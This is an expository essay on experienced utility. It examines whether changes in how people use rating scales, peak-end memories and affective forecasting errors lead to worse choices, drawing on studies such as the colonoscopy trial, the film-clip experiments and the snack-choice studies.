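Differences in how people use the scale are less of a problem for Kahneman's test, which can compare two episodes in the same person's life. If Ana gives high numbers to everything, her ratings of the walk and the novel will both be high. But the way a person uses the scale also changes over time. When Benjamin and colleagues surveyed people again, typically seven weeks later, only about half of the variation in people's general tendency to give higher numbers had persisted.

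Nearly all of this evidence also comes from questions about life as a whole, not about feelings at a particular moment. People may well use the numbers more consistently for a toothache than for a decade of marriage, but we can't learn whether they do from studies of life satisfaction.

### Recovery or a new yardstick

Changes in how people use a rating scale are most troublesome when they come with the event being studied. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) used experience sampling to compare people whose kidneys had failed with healthy people, and found no evidence that the patients' moods were worse. The natural interpretation is adaptation, meaning that the patients' feelings had recovered as they got used to their treatment. But the patients may instead have recalibrated the scale. A patient who has had some terrible days may call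 an ordinary tired afternoon a 7, though she would have called it a 5 before she fell ill. Asking her in the moment avoids errors of memory, but it doesn't prevent this change in how she uses the scale.

In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) express the difference in two equations. Let c be a person's circumstances, s the standard she has become used to, h her actual satisfaction and f the way she turns that satisfaction into a rating.

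- Adaptation: rating = f(h(c, s)). The standard changes how satisfied she is.
- Recalibration: rating = f(h(c), s). The standard changes only the number she gives.

Both equations can produce the same series of ratings, and Prati and Senik say that no study has yet definitively separated them. (Both processes could also be going on at once.)

Prati and Senik estimate recalibration by asking people to rate their past again on today's scale. Suppose a woman rated her life 7 before an illness and rates it 7 again two years into it, but now gives her old life a 9. If she remembers that life accurately, she must be using the scale differently now, and her life has become worse even though she rated it 7 both times. If the whole scale has shifted by two points, her present life is worth 7 − 2 = 5 on the old scale. If the bottom has stayed fixed and the scale has stretched or shrunk, her present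 life is worth 7 × 7/9, or about 5.4, on the old scale.

But she may not remember accurately. Prati and Senik allow for memory errors, but assume that their average size is the same however long ago the remembered time was. That may be reasonable for a whole population in normal times, but it is less convincing for someone who is ill and has an obvious reason to think fondly of being well. In an earlier paper, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), Prati and Senik found that more than 50,000 Europeans tended to understate their past happiness, and treated this as a bias in recall. They now use the same kind of gap between remembered and reported happiness to measure recalibration.

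The correction turns a flat record of American life satisfaction between 1959 and 2008 into one that rises roughly in line with national income. In Ukraine, people reported about the same average satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. The corrected figures show a fall, which is more believable.

Studies of spinal injuries show why the two explanations are hard to separate. In a famous 1978 study, people paralysed in accidents rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group did. According to Prati and Senik, the study is often misquoted as showing that their happiness recovered completely. The paralysed people also rated their lives before the accident more highly than the comparison group rated their own past. The accident might have made them nostalgic or changed what they meant by a high number.

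The answer affects whose choices look mistaken. Someone who gives up a great deal to avoid kidney failure will seem to have given up too much if patients' moods really recover. If patients have only changed how they use the rating scale, the sacrifice may have been reasonable.

### What a good scale would still leave out

Even if the numbers were evenly spaced and never changed their meaning, the record would still have to meet Read's first condition, comprehensiveness, by capturing everything the person feels at each moment. A guest who is asked "How are you enjoying the party?" may rate the party and leave out her worry about a medical test. Asking how she feels overall is better, but she then has to combine the enjoyment and the worry into one number, and she may not have a settled way to do that. If she is asked about several feelings separately, the analyst has to combine them instead.

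Read's second condition requires, in part, that an episode leave the rest of a person's life unchanged, and no rating scale can guarantee that. Edgeworth wanted his imaginary instrument to add up pleasure into the infinite future, which would at least include every after-effect on that person.

A randomized experiment can avoid part of the difficulty. If a researcher randomly chooses which patients get the fast dental treatment, they can sample both groups' feelings over the next month, whatever the cause, and compare them. The difference will include any after-effects in that month, and the researcher doesn't have to work out which bad moods the treatment caused. But the difference is an average for those patients, and the treatment may affect someone with a fear of dentists quite differently.

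Fryxell's theory starts from preferences over experiences instead of ratings, and it would make differences between experiences meaningful, as trade-offs require. If a person's preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, they determine the total for each experience, except for the choice of unit. It then makes sense to say that one experience is twice as good as another. Using these totals to make decisions about several people requires a further ethical postulate.

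It is hard to know which preferences to use. The men in the cold-water experiment had just lived through both trials, and most preferred the longer one. If an analyst applied Fryxell's sum to that preference and assumed the first minute was the same in both trials, the extra half-minute would have to count as good, but the men's ratings show that it hurt. Fryxell's theory explains what could make up a scale with meaningful totals, but an analyst still needs an independent way to tell when people have ranked their experiences accurately.

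### Evidence that would settle it

More ratings of the usual kind won't answer Bond and Lang, because any set of ratings is consistent with many different spacings between the points on the scale. Researchers could instead give volunteers short, strong pains and long, mild ones, show them a full record of each, and ask which was worse overall. With enough comparisons, they could work out how much each level of pain counts and check whether the result matched the spacing people report with sliders. Close agreement would make trade-offs much more trustworthy. If the two methods disagreed, an analyst would have no good reason to call either choice a mistake.

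To test whether people use rating scales differently after their circumstances change, researchers need to reach them before the change. For example, they could ask patients to report their moods at random moments before and after a kidney transplant, and also to rate things that stay the same, such as the darkness of a circle or the discomfort of a mildly hot pad. If the patients' mood ratings rose while the others stayed the same, they would probably be feeling better. But the test could miss a change that affected only how they rate their moods. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that habits common to all kinds of questions account for only about three-fifths of the differences in how people use scales.

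An analyst can follow Kaiser and Lepinteur's recommendation for survey research and state how uneven a scale would have to be to reverse each result. For the two dental treatments, a C of 0.08 is enough to do this. That is about half the average they found, so the result is much too easily reversed to justify telling the patient she chose wrongly.

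## Do peak-end memories lead to worse choices?

If the dental patient needs treatment again next year, she won't have her old pain ratings in front of her and will probably choose by what she remembers. Many studies suggest that remembered utility differs from total utility, mainly because people take little account of how long an experience lasted. Far fewer have tested whether people make worse choices as a result. They may not, because an inaccurate memory can still put the options in the right order.

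### Peaks, endings and length

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students plotless film clips of subjects such as penguins diving off a glacier or victims of the Holocaust. Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times as long. Little changed during a clip, so the long version mostly showed more of the same. The students reported how they felt from second to second during each clip, then marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure they had experienced overall.

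The table shows how closely such evaluations follow the most intense moment, the final moments and the length of the experience. It includes data from 101 colonoscopy patients, who rated their discomfort every minute during procedures lasting 4 to 69 minutes. The last row comes from a meta-analysis of 174 estimates of the peak-end effect, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022).

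| What people evaluated | Correlation with peak and end | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant film clips | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Unpleasant film clips | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Colonoscopies | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Meta-analysis | 0.58 | about zero |

Length correlated modestly with evaluations of the unpleasant clips because viewers felt worse the longer those clips went on, so the long versions had worse peaks and worse endings. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman allowed for this, the correlation dropped to −0.02. The students had noticed the difference in length, and on average judged the long clips to be twice as long as the short ones, but it made no separate contribution to their evaluations.

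Viewers rated their displeasure at an average of 65 out of 100 for the long unpleasant clips and 55 for the short ones. If displeasure adds up over time, a clip three times as long should be about three times as bad, or worse if the feeling intensifies. The rating line ended at 100, so it couldn't show a threefold difference from 55, but it had room for a difference much larger than 10 points.

Some of the pleasant clips were rated less pleasant in their long version than in their short one. Viewers of the long clip of waves breaking on a beach felt positive throughout, on average, yet rated it 45 for pleasure, while viewers of the short version rated it 51. This violates temporal monotonicity, since the long version only added pleasant seconds. But only 16 students saw each version, so this particular difference could easily be due to chance.

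In a second experiment, 96 other students ranked the clips after seeing all of them. Some knew beforehand that they would have to do this, and others learned of it only at the end. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 among those who knew and 0.12 among those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance. Everyday memories are probably more like those of the students who didn't know, because people rarely expect to have to rank their experiences later.

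### A plain average does about as well

The peak-end rule is less distinctive than these correlations suggest. Alaybek and colleagues found that the average of a person's feelings during an experience predicts their later evaluation about as well as the peak and end do. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated each viewer's average feeling in the film experiment, but dropped it from their analysis because it added no new information.

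Peak, final and average feelings are hard to test separately because they usually rise and fall together. If a film is mildly unpleasant throughout, all three are nearly the same. Among the unpleasant clips, peak and final feelings correlated at 0.91. A researcher who tests only the peak-end rule on such material will find support for it, but would have found about as much support for the average.

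It matters whether people judge an episode by its peak and end or by its average, because the two rules lead to different errors. But both ignore duration, so both can make a longer episode of pain seem better than a shorter one. The discomfort series 2-5-8 has an average of 5, and adding five more minutes at 4 lowers the average to 4.75, even though the person has suffered more. So the finding about averages doesn't show that memory respects temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain makes an episode worse overall.

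Someone who remembers episodes by their average will make no mistakes between episodes of equal length, because ranking them by average gives the same order as ranking them by total. If they remember by peaks and endings instead, they can still go wrong, for example by preferring pain rated 8-5-2 to pain rated 2-5-8, even though the sums are the same. If averages explain memory as well as peaks and endings do, the evidence for bias is strong only where episodes differ in length.

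Evaluations of whole days also support this more favourable view. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), which reviews the limits of the peak-end rule, describes a study of three national samples that used the day reconstruction method. People's average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted how they evaluated the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. Because waking days are about the same length, ranking them by this average is nearly the same as ranking them by total utility. However, people rated both their feelings during the day and the day as a whole from memory, which may have made the two agree more closely.

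Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, found a similar result with forty students who watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. The students' average feelings predicted their overall evaluation better than the peak and the ending did. But they rated the film scene by scene only after it was over and they had retold the plot, so the study compared one set of memories with another. That makes it weaker evidence about experience than the film clips, for which students moved a knob while watching.

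### Why endings sometimes matter

Endings sometimes have a large effect, and Fredrickson and Kahneman describe two earlier experiments that suggest why. In the first, students spent several hours getting to know a stranger. Those who believed they wouldn't meet again judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last conversation. Those who expected to continue another day gave that conversation no special weight, though it was just as recent. In the second, people joined a simulated queue that looked unusually short, and they stayed hopeful for quite a while as it moved slowly. Their later evaluations reflected only their disappointment when they gave up hope, not the pleasant anticipation before it.

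In both cases people learned in the last moments how things had turned out. Later experiments support this reading. They reproduced the usual findings about endings, but a moment didn't count extra simply because it came last, and other processes helped to produce the effect. This makes it risky to generalize from cold water, where the ending brings relief, to experiences whose last minutes have no particular meaning.

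The peak-end rule can fail altogether for small pleasures. In 2008 Do, Rupert and Wolford reported that trick-or-treating children were less happy with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tested the same idea with 988 people aged 2 to 97 and did not observe the rule. They estimate that the original candy experiment had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

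In the largest of three experiments, people rated a Mars bar 5.72 out of 7, a lollipop 4.53, and a Mars bar followed by a lollipop 5.76. The third experiment was less clear, because children aged 8 to 15 were somewhat less pleased with magnetic rocks followed by a wooden craft stick than with the rocks alone. Together, the experiments made the absence of a peak-end effect nearly eight times as likely as its presence.

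These results count against the peak-end rule, but they don't show that people add up pleasures either, since adding a lollipop to a Mars bar hardly raised its rating. Nobody ate anything before giving a rating, so the experiments couldn't test whether people neglect how long an experience lasts. They are better evidence of how people react to gifts than of how people remember experiences.

Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, found that people's preferences also depend on how soon after an experience they judge it. In nine studies, 569 people opened boxes of objects with different values, as if at a garage sale. All the boxes had the same total value, but in some the valuable objects came together at the beginning, middle or end. Soon afterwards, people strongly preferred boxes with the best objects at the beginning. When they first evaluated the boxes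 after a night's delay, they liked all three kinds equally, so a good ending had no advantage at either time.

The peak-end rule may also weaken with time. According to the 2026 review, peaks and endings predicted evaluations over short intervals but lost their predictive power somewhere between three and seven weeks, after which people relied more on general knowledge about the event. After a year, the dental patient may rely on what she thinks dentistry is like. *Affective integration in climate change communication* (2026) is more favourable to the rule, listing replications of peak and end effects with pictures, smells and demanding memory tasks.

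People can neglect how long something lasts even when they don't have to remember it. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Diener, Wirtz and Oishi had people judge descriptions of whole lives. Respondents rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with extra, mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it included extra, moderately bad years. Averaging the quality of the years would produce both judgments. Respondents had the information in front of them, so a better memory wouldn't have helped, and at least part of the problem lies in how people form evaluations.

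### When a memory becomes a bad choice

Someone who says that the dentist "wasn't too bad" may mean only that it didn't hurt much at any point. That is a sensible answer to a casual question, and it can be true however long the appointment took. But because her impression leaves out duration, it can mislead her if she later uses it to choose between a long treatment and a short one.

It is possible to work out when this would cost her something. Suppose the average pain is a in one treatment and b in another, and they last s and t minutes. If she goes by averages, she will choose the first whenever a is less than b. That gives her more total pain if a × s is greater than b × t, or in other words if

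s ÷ t > b ÷ a.

With pain of 3 for 22 minutes or 4 for 20 minutes, the milder treatment is also better in total, at 66 against 80. With pain of 3 for 60 minutes, it is much worse, at 180. Averages therefore mislead people most when options differ greatly in length and only slightly in intensity. (The calculation assumes that a point of pain is worth the same everywhere on the scale.)

Such cases certainly exist, but people often don't have to rely on memory to know how long an experience lasts. A travel website gives the duration of a flight, and a judge states the length of a prison sentence. Fredrickson and Kahneman think people neglect duration because memorable moments come to mind more easily, and suppose that drawing attention to time might correct this. If so, memory does the most harm when people choose by a general impression and nothing draws their attention to duration.

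In the cold-water experiment, most men chose to repeat the longer trial, which was roughly the shorter trial with extra discomfort added. Experiments with unpleasant noises found similar violations of dominance, in which people choose an option that is worse in one respect and no better in any other. With noises, this means choosing a sound that contains the whole alternative plus more unpleasant noise. These choices are the best evidence that memory can lead people to a worse experience, because the added stretch has no benefit.

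These results don't prove that people ignore length completely. Someone could count the extra seconds against the longer noise and still prefer it because its ending improved her impression more than the added length worsened it. People also notice length more when an experiment draws attention to it, such as by asking them to compare several noises that differ mainly in length.

A preference for good endings can distort choices about gains as well. In *Why our obsession with happy endings can lead to bad decisions* (2020), Martin Vestergaard, who had studied the effect with brain imaging, uses five rounds of poker as an example. Winning twice in the middle brings more enjoyment overall than winning once at the end, but people don't always realize it. In *'Happy ending effect' can bias future decisions, say scientists* (2020), he extends the point to politicians, who try to look strong and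 successful towards the end of their time in office.

The political example is less convincing, because a voter is choosing the next term, not a repeat of the last one. A government's final year may be a better guide to its next year than its first year was. Similarly, a runner who hated her first month of training but enjoyed the third should expect the next month to be more like the third, so a memory that favours the ending will be useful to her. A bias towards endings is most harmful when the whole episode will repeat from the start, as with a medical procedure.

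Selective memory also needn't lead to poor valuations. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) showed people sequences of seven numbers and had them bid credits for each sequence. A sequence was worth the average of its numbers, and the credits people earned on two randomly chosen trials became a small cash bonus. Some participants didn't know whether they would have to bid or recall the numbers, and seem to have prepared for both. They remembered 50 per cent of the numbers, compared with 61 per cent among people who only had to remember. In a simulation, bids based on remembering 61 per cent of the numbers were about as accurate as the bids people actually made. However, nobody could lose credits by neglecting a sequence's length, because its value was an average.

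### The colonoscopy trial

Most of these experiments involve seconds or minutes of something trivial. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether changing a memory would change an important decision. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients at a Toronto hospital to a standard colonoscopy (345 patients) or an extended one (337). At the end of the extended procedure, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This is uncomfortable, but usually less so than the earlier part of the procedure.

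Staff opened a sealed envelope with the patient's assignment only after the instrument had reached its farthest point, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then. They didn't tell patients which version they were having. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and once the sedatives had worn off they rated the total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line. The researchers then used billing records to see who came back for another colonoscopy, over a median follow-up of 5.3 years.

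| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Average pain × length | 99 | 97 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending made patients' memories of the colonoscopy slightly less unpleasant. Remembered discomfort fell by half a point, and 8 per cent of patients in the extended group ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, compared with 14 per cent in the standard group. Because patients were randomly assigned to the two versions, this is stronger evidence that endings affect memory than any correlation. Remembered discomfort again correlated most strongly with average pain (0.56), followed by the worst pain (0.44), pain at the end (0.33) and length (0.10).

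It is tempting to describe the extended group as people who suffered more and remembered less. The measured totals don't show that. Multiplying average pain by average length gives 99 point-minutes for the standard procedure and 97 for the extended one, so the extended group had, if anything, slightly less pain. (Multiplying the averages is reasonable here because pain and length were almost unrelated across patients.)

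The trial was too small to measure the pain of the extra time. Procedures varied so much between patients that chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 point-minutes between the groups. The extended procedure was on average less than a minute longer, and a minute at a pain rating of 1.7 adds only 1.7 point-minutes. The claim that the extended procedure involved more pain therefore depends on the trial's design. Doctors added time and took nothing away, and temporal monotonicity implies that adding painful time can't make a procedure better overall.

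Many patients may have felt no pain while the instrument rested. The average pain in the last three minutes was 1.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0 on a scale that can't go below zero, which suggests that a good number reported little or no pain. Anyone who felt nothing during that time would have gained a better memory of the procedure without any extra pain.

The effect on later behaviour is much less certain. The difference in return rates, 53 against 48 per cent, was not statistically significant. The odds of returning were 18 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 13 per cent decrease to a 59 per cent increase. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings, the estimated increase in odds rose to 41 per cent, with an interval from 2 to 96 per cent and a P value of 0.038.

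The researchers had good reason to adjust, because by chance the standard group contained more people who were likely to return anyway. For example, 47 per cent of the standard group had already had a colonoscopy, compared with 41 per cent of the extended group. But the researchers chose the three factors to adjust for with a stepwise procedure, which selects whatever best predicts the outcome in the same data, and the adjusted result only just reaches significance. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, says simply that return rates were significantly higher, which makes the finding sound firmer than it is.

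Nearly all the difference came from patients with few of the factors that predicted a return. Among these 426 people, 43 per cent of the extended group came back, compared with 32 per cent of the standard group. Among the rest, the figures were 72 and 71 per cent. This makes sense, because a patient whose doctor has found something worrying will probably return even if she remembers the procedure as very unpleasant. But the trial showed no clear overall effect, so this subgroup result needs to be replicated.

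The trial offers some evidence that people base their choices on memory. The pain that patients reported during the procedure didn't significantly predict whether they returned, but their later evaluations of it did. Of those who ranked colonoscopy the worst of the eight experiences, 45 per cent came back, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it the best. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how anxious they were about their health.

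### A distorted memory can improve a decision

Even if the extended procedure did bring more patients back, returning wasn't necessarily a bad choice. Patients were deciding whether to have another colonoscopy, not which version to have, and the pain of the last few minutes matters far less to that decision than the chance of catching cancer early. Redelmeier and colleagues give a 50-year-old's risk of dying of colorectal cancer by age 80 as 2.5 per cent. A patient who stays away because she remembers the worst moment too vividly could lose years of life to avoid half an hour of discomfort.

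They cite evidence that painful memories keep people away from medical examinations. About 20 per cent of women who refuse mammograms give the pain of earlier ones as their only reason. If these women overestimate how bad the next examination will be, or give the pain too much weight against their health, a memory that understates the past pain may partly offset that error and bring them closer to the decision they would make with full information.

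Among patients who were unlikely to return, the extended procedure produced about one extra return for every nine people treated. Even if all nine had the full three extra minutes at a pain of 1.7, their added pain would total 46 point-minutes, about half the pain of one colonoscopy. That is little added pain if the extra visit was medically useful. But not everyone needs a repeat colonoscopy, and the researchers didn't know what each patient's doctor had advised. A needless one puts the patient through nearly 100 point-minutes of pain and carries some risk. To know whether the better memory improved people's decisions, the researchers would have had to count the returns that were worth making.

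Researchers have since tried the idea in other procedures. In *Adding a Nonpainful End to Reduce Pain Recollection of Pap Smear Screening*, Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 266 women in Taiwan to an ordinary or a modified test for cervical cancer. In the modified test, the operator held the instrument still for an extra 15 seconds before removing it (*How to reduce pain recollection*, 2023), and the women later recalled less pain. If those seconds were painless, as intended, the women remembered the test more favorably without having felt any more pain. Their total utility was then no lower, so judging by experience gives no reason to object to the method.

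The extra step raises a question of consent, because neither the women nor the colonoscopy patients knew about it. Armitage argues that most people would think it matters that a doctor was prolonging a painful procedure for no immediate medical benefit, and that patients can't refuse something they don't know about. Explaining the step might weaken its effect on memory, though nobody has tested this. He points out that doctors could relieve the worst pain instead. That would improve both the experience and the memory of it, and telling the patient wouldn't undermine the benefit.

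### Experiments that could decide it

To find out how memory misleads people, researchers need episodes where the rival rules predict different choices. Suppose volunteers hear unpleasant noises and rate their discomfort every minute. Higher numbers in the table mean more discomfort.

| Discomfort each minute | Total | Average | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-6-6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 6-6-6-4 | 22 | 5.5 | 5 |
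| 4-6-6-6 | 22 | 5.5 | 6 |

Anyone who minimizes total discomfort will ask to repeat the three-minute noise. If people prefer both four-minute noises to it, they are averaging their discomfort. If they prefer a four-minute noise only when the quiet minute comes last, the ending explains their choice. The researchers would have to adjust the volume until the ratings followed these patterns, because a quiet start might make the later minutes feel louder. They should also have some volunteers choose the next day and others two months later, since peaks and endings seem to matter less over time.

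The main problem with the evidence on medical decisions is that the trials are too small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between return rates of 48 and 53 per cent, researchers would need about 1,560 patients in each group, more than four times as many as in the colonoscopy trial. They should also decide which factors to adjust for before the trial begins.

A larger trial of the modified test for cervical cancer is now under way at several centres in Taiwan. According to its entry in WhichTrial, a directory of clinical trials, it began in March 2026, should finish in December 2030, and will examine whether women take part in later screening. OCRA's *Ameliorated Pap Tests and Cervical Cancer Screening Participation* adds that participants will rate their pain every five seconds during the test and recall it three months later. The trial could show that a gentler ending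 brings women back, but not whether they would accept more pain for a better memory, because the added step is meant to be painless.

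## Telling a wrong forecast from a different goal

A woman who skips her next screening test may expect more pain than she would feel. Another may predict the pain accurately and still prefer to spend the morning at work. Better information would probably change the first woman's mind but not the second's. A researcher can't tell the two apart from attendance records alone, and would also need to know how each woman expected each option to feel and how each option did feel.

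Suppose she chooses option A over option B.

| Expected to feel better | Did feel better | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | No sign of a mistake |
| A | B | She relied on a wrong forecast |
| B | B | She had another aim, or her self-control failed |
| B | A | Her forecast was wrong, but something else decided the choice |

Ana's walks look like a forecasting mistake because she expects to enjoy the hill more than the novel but ends up enjoying it less. If she still went after seeing the record of her last climb, she might want the exercise or be unable to resist the hill, but her mood ratings couldn't show which.

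A forecasting error also has to be large enough to change the choice. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review of research on how people predict their feelings, describes patients who expected a kidney transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100. A year after the operation, they put the improvement at 15. Suppose a patient considers the risk and discomfort of surgery as bad as losing c points. She will agree to the operation if c is below 25, but with an accurate forecast she would agree only if c were below 15. If c is 5, she makes the right choice despite her wrong forecast. Her error leads her to the wrong choice only if c is between 15 and 25.

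### Snacks for next week

In 2006 Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler collected several cases in which people seem not to choose what they will enjoy most. One involves choosing food while hungry. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam choose a free snack to receive a week later, at a stated time. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, and the delivery was also set for one of those two times. The options were healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again and pretended not to know their first choices.

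| Hungry when choosing ahead | Hungry on the day | Chose an unhealthy snack ahead | Fruit choosers who switched on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 39 of 50 | 82% |
| No | Yes | 27 of 50 | 82% |
| Yes | No | 22 of 50 | 69% |
| No | No | 13 of 50 | 62% |

People took next week's hunger into account, but their current hunger also affected their choices. Of those who would get their snack in the late afternoon, 39 chose something unhealthy if they were hungry when choosing, compared with 27 if they had just eaten. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to exaggerate how closely future tastes will resemble present ones.

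It is harder to find anyone in Read and van Leeuwen's study who clearly chose wrongly because of hunger. If hunger had misled the 22 people who ordered an unhealthy snack for after lunch, some of them should have switched to fruit once they were full, but none did. They may have felt bound by their first choice, which Read and van Leeuwen think influenced the second, or they may still have found chocolate attractive after lunch. The study provides evidence about how choices changed, but nobody rated how much they enjoyed the snack.

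Projection bias doesn't explain why most of the people who had chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy on the day. Among those who were hungry both times, 9 of the 11 fruit choosers switched, though they could have predicted their future appetite from their present one. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. Such people know how strong the desire will be, but they ask their future selves for self-control they won't exercise now.

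They illustrate this with a model in which people count everything after the present period at half its value. Suppose fruit brings 25 points of utility at first and 200 later, while chocolate brings 100 at first and 100 later.

| | Fruit | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Value when choosing a week ahead | (25 + 200) ÷ 2 = 112.5 | (100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 100 |
| Value when choosing on the day | 25 + 200 ÷ 2 = 125 | 100 + 100 ÷ 2 = 150 |
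| Total without discounting | 225 | 200 |

The person plans to eat fruit but then takes the chocolate, without misjudging how either will feel. If these numbers were real measurements of experienced utility, then under time neutrality the last-minute switch would be the error. But a researcher who measured only the first period would record 25 for the fruit and 100 for the chocolate, and conclude that the plan was the error.

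### Variety and side-by-side comparison

People also seem to choose too much variety when they choose for several occasions at once. *How Variety Alters Experience* (Brown and Feinberg, 2004) describes a 1990 experiment by Itamar Simonson in which people who picked three chocolate bars for three later occasions chose a wider variety than people who picked one bar each time. This tendency, known as diversification bias, need not be a mistake. Someone who doesn't know which bar she will want later may sensibly choose different ones as insurance.

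Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman also measured enjoyment. *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (1999) reports that people switched to songs they liked less, although they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. The listeners hadn't grown tired of their favourites, and the favourites didn't benefit from the contrast with weaker songs. Afterwards, however, people rated the varied sequences higher than those made up only of favourites.

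Variety made the listening less pleasant but the memory of it better. Whether choosing variety was a mistake depends partly on what the listeners wanted. Earlier work by Kahneman and Jackie Snell, which Read and van Leeuwen cite, found that people greatly overestimate how quickly they will tire of the same food or music. A listener who adds weaker songs because she expects to tire of her favorites is relying on a wrong forecast. But another listener may add them because she wants to remember the playlist as interesting, and variety gives her that. A researcher could tell the two apart by asking listeners beforehand how much they expect to enjoy each song and how they expect to rate the whole sequence.

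Kahneman and Thaler's loudspeaker example is about how people compare options. In the shop, a customer can switch between two pairs and hear that one sounds slightly better. If she buys that pair even though it is uglier, she has nothing to compare it with at home. She can no longer hear the small advantage she paid for, but she still sees the ugly cabinets every evening.

Hsee (1998) found a related effect: people who saw each option on its own judged a less valuable one more favourably than a more valuable one. These were judgments of value, so we have to infer how living with either option would feel. Coleman describes a study closer to everyday life, in which students were about to be assigned to dormitories at random. They thought the buildings' physical features would affect their happiness more than the social features would, yet when researchers asked them directly, they said social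 life mattered more. The dormitories differed much more in their physical features than in their social life, so comparing them drew attention to the buildings. Because the university assigned the rooms, the study doesn't show that anyone chose the wrong one.

### Forecasts about tenure, California and illness

Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that professors without tenure, a permanent university post, overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being refused it. Psychologists call this kind of error the impact bias, and people also made it when predicting how they would feel after a romance ended or after an unwanted pregnancy-test result.

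Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, argue that people overestimate how long their distress will last because they are generally unaware of what the paper calls the psychological immune system, the mental processes that make bad events easier to bear. Gilbert and Ebert point out that people mispredict their feelings even when they know the time, place and manner of an event in advance, so the error is not always due to surprises in how events unfold.

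Attention can also mislead people, as in David Schkade and Kahneman's 1998 study of California. According to Coleman, residents of California and the Midwest reported nearly the same life satisfaction, about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5. But people in both regions expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians were happier with their weather, and people comparing the two places tend to think of the weather first. Coleman calls this focalism, which means giving too much weight to whatever one is thinking about.

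The errors about illness are larger. In the dialysis study by Riis and colleagues, patients' average mood was 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, and healthy people's was 0.8. The healthy people predicted that they would average −0.4 on dialysis, a drop of 1.2 points, but the two groups differed by only 0.1. The patients thought they would average 1.2 if they were healthy. Most of them had presumably been healthy once, so lack of experience can't be the whole explanation.

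Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, argue that such errors distort people's preferences, and that a government could avoid the distortion by measuring experience. The argument is reasonable, but it requires that people base their choices on these forecasts, which most of this evidence doesn't show. For example, a professor may want tenure for the freedom to pursue her research, and would work just as hard for it if she knew she would recover from being refused.

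| Case | What researchers measured | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Snacks | Choices a week ahead and on the day | What people expected to enjoy, and what they did enjoy |
| Songs | Choices, enjoyment and later ratings | Why listeners wanted variety |
| Tenure | Forecasts and later happiness | Whether the forecasts affected anyone's choices |
| California | Forecasts and life satisfaction | Whether anyone would move because of the forecasts |
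| Dialysis | Forecasts and moods sampled during the day | What people would give up to avoid kidney failure |
| Medical residencies | Forecasts and real rankings | How the hospital years felt |

Only the song and dialysis studies measured feelings close to when people had them. The California comparison used ratings of life satisfaction, so even a perfect forecast of those ratings might be a poor forecast of experienced utility.

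### Did people misread the question?

Some of the impact bias may come from how researchers measure it. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how happy they will feel "in general" a few days later. After the event, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think about the election. If so, researchers are comparing a prediction of one feeling with a report of another.

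They tested this with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. The wording of the question made almost no difference. McCain supporters gave an average of 3.01 when asked how they would feel in general and 3.06 when asked how they would feel about Obama's victory.

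The wording did matter after the election. McCain supporters asked how they felt in general were much happier than they had predicted, but those asked how they felt about the result were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Predictions correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result but at only 0.30 with feelings in general. In a separate study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had thought it was about the election.

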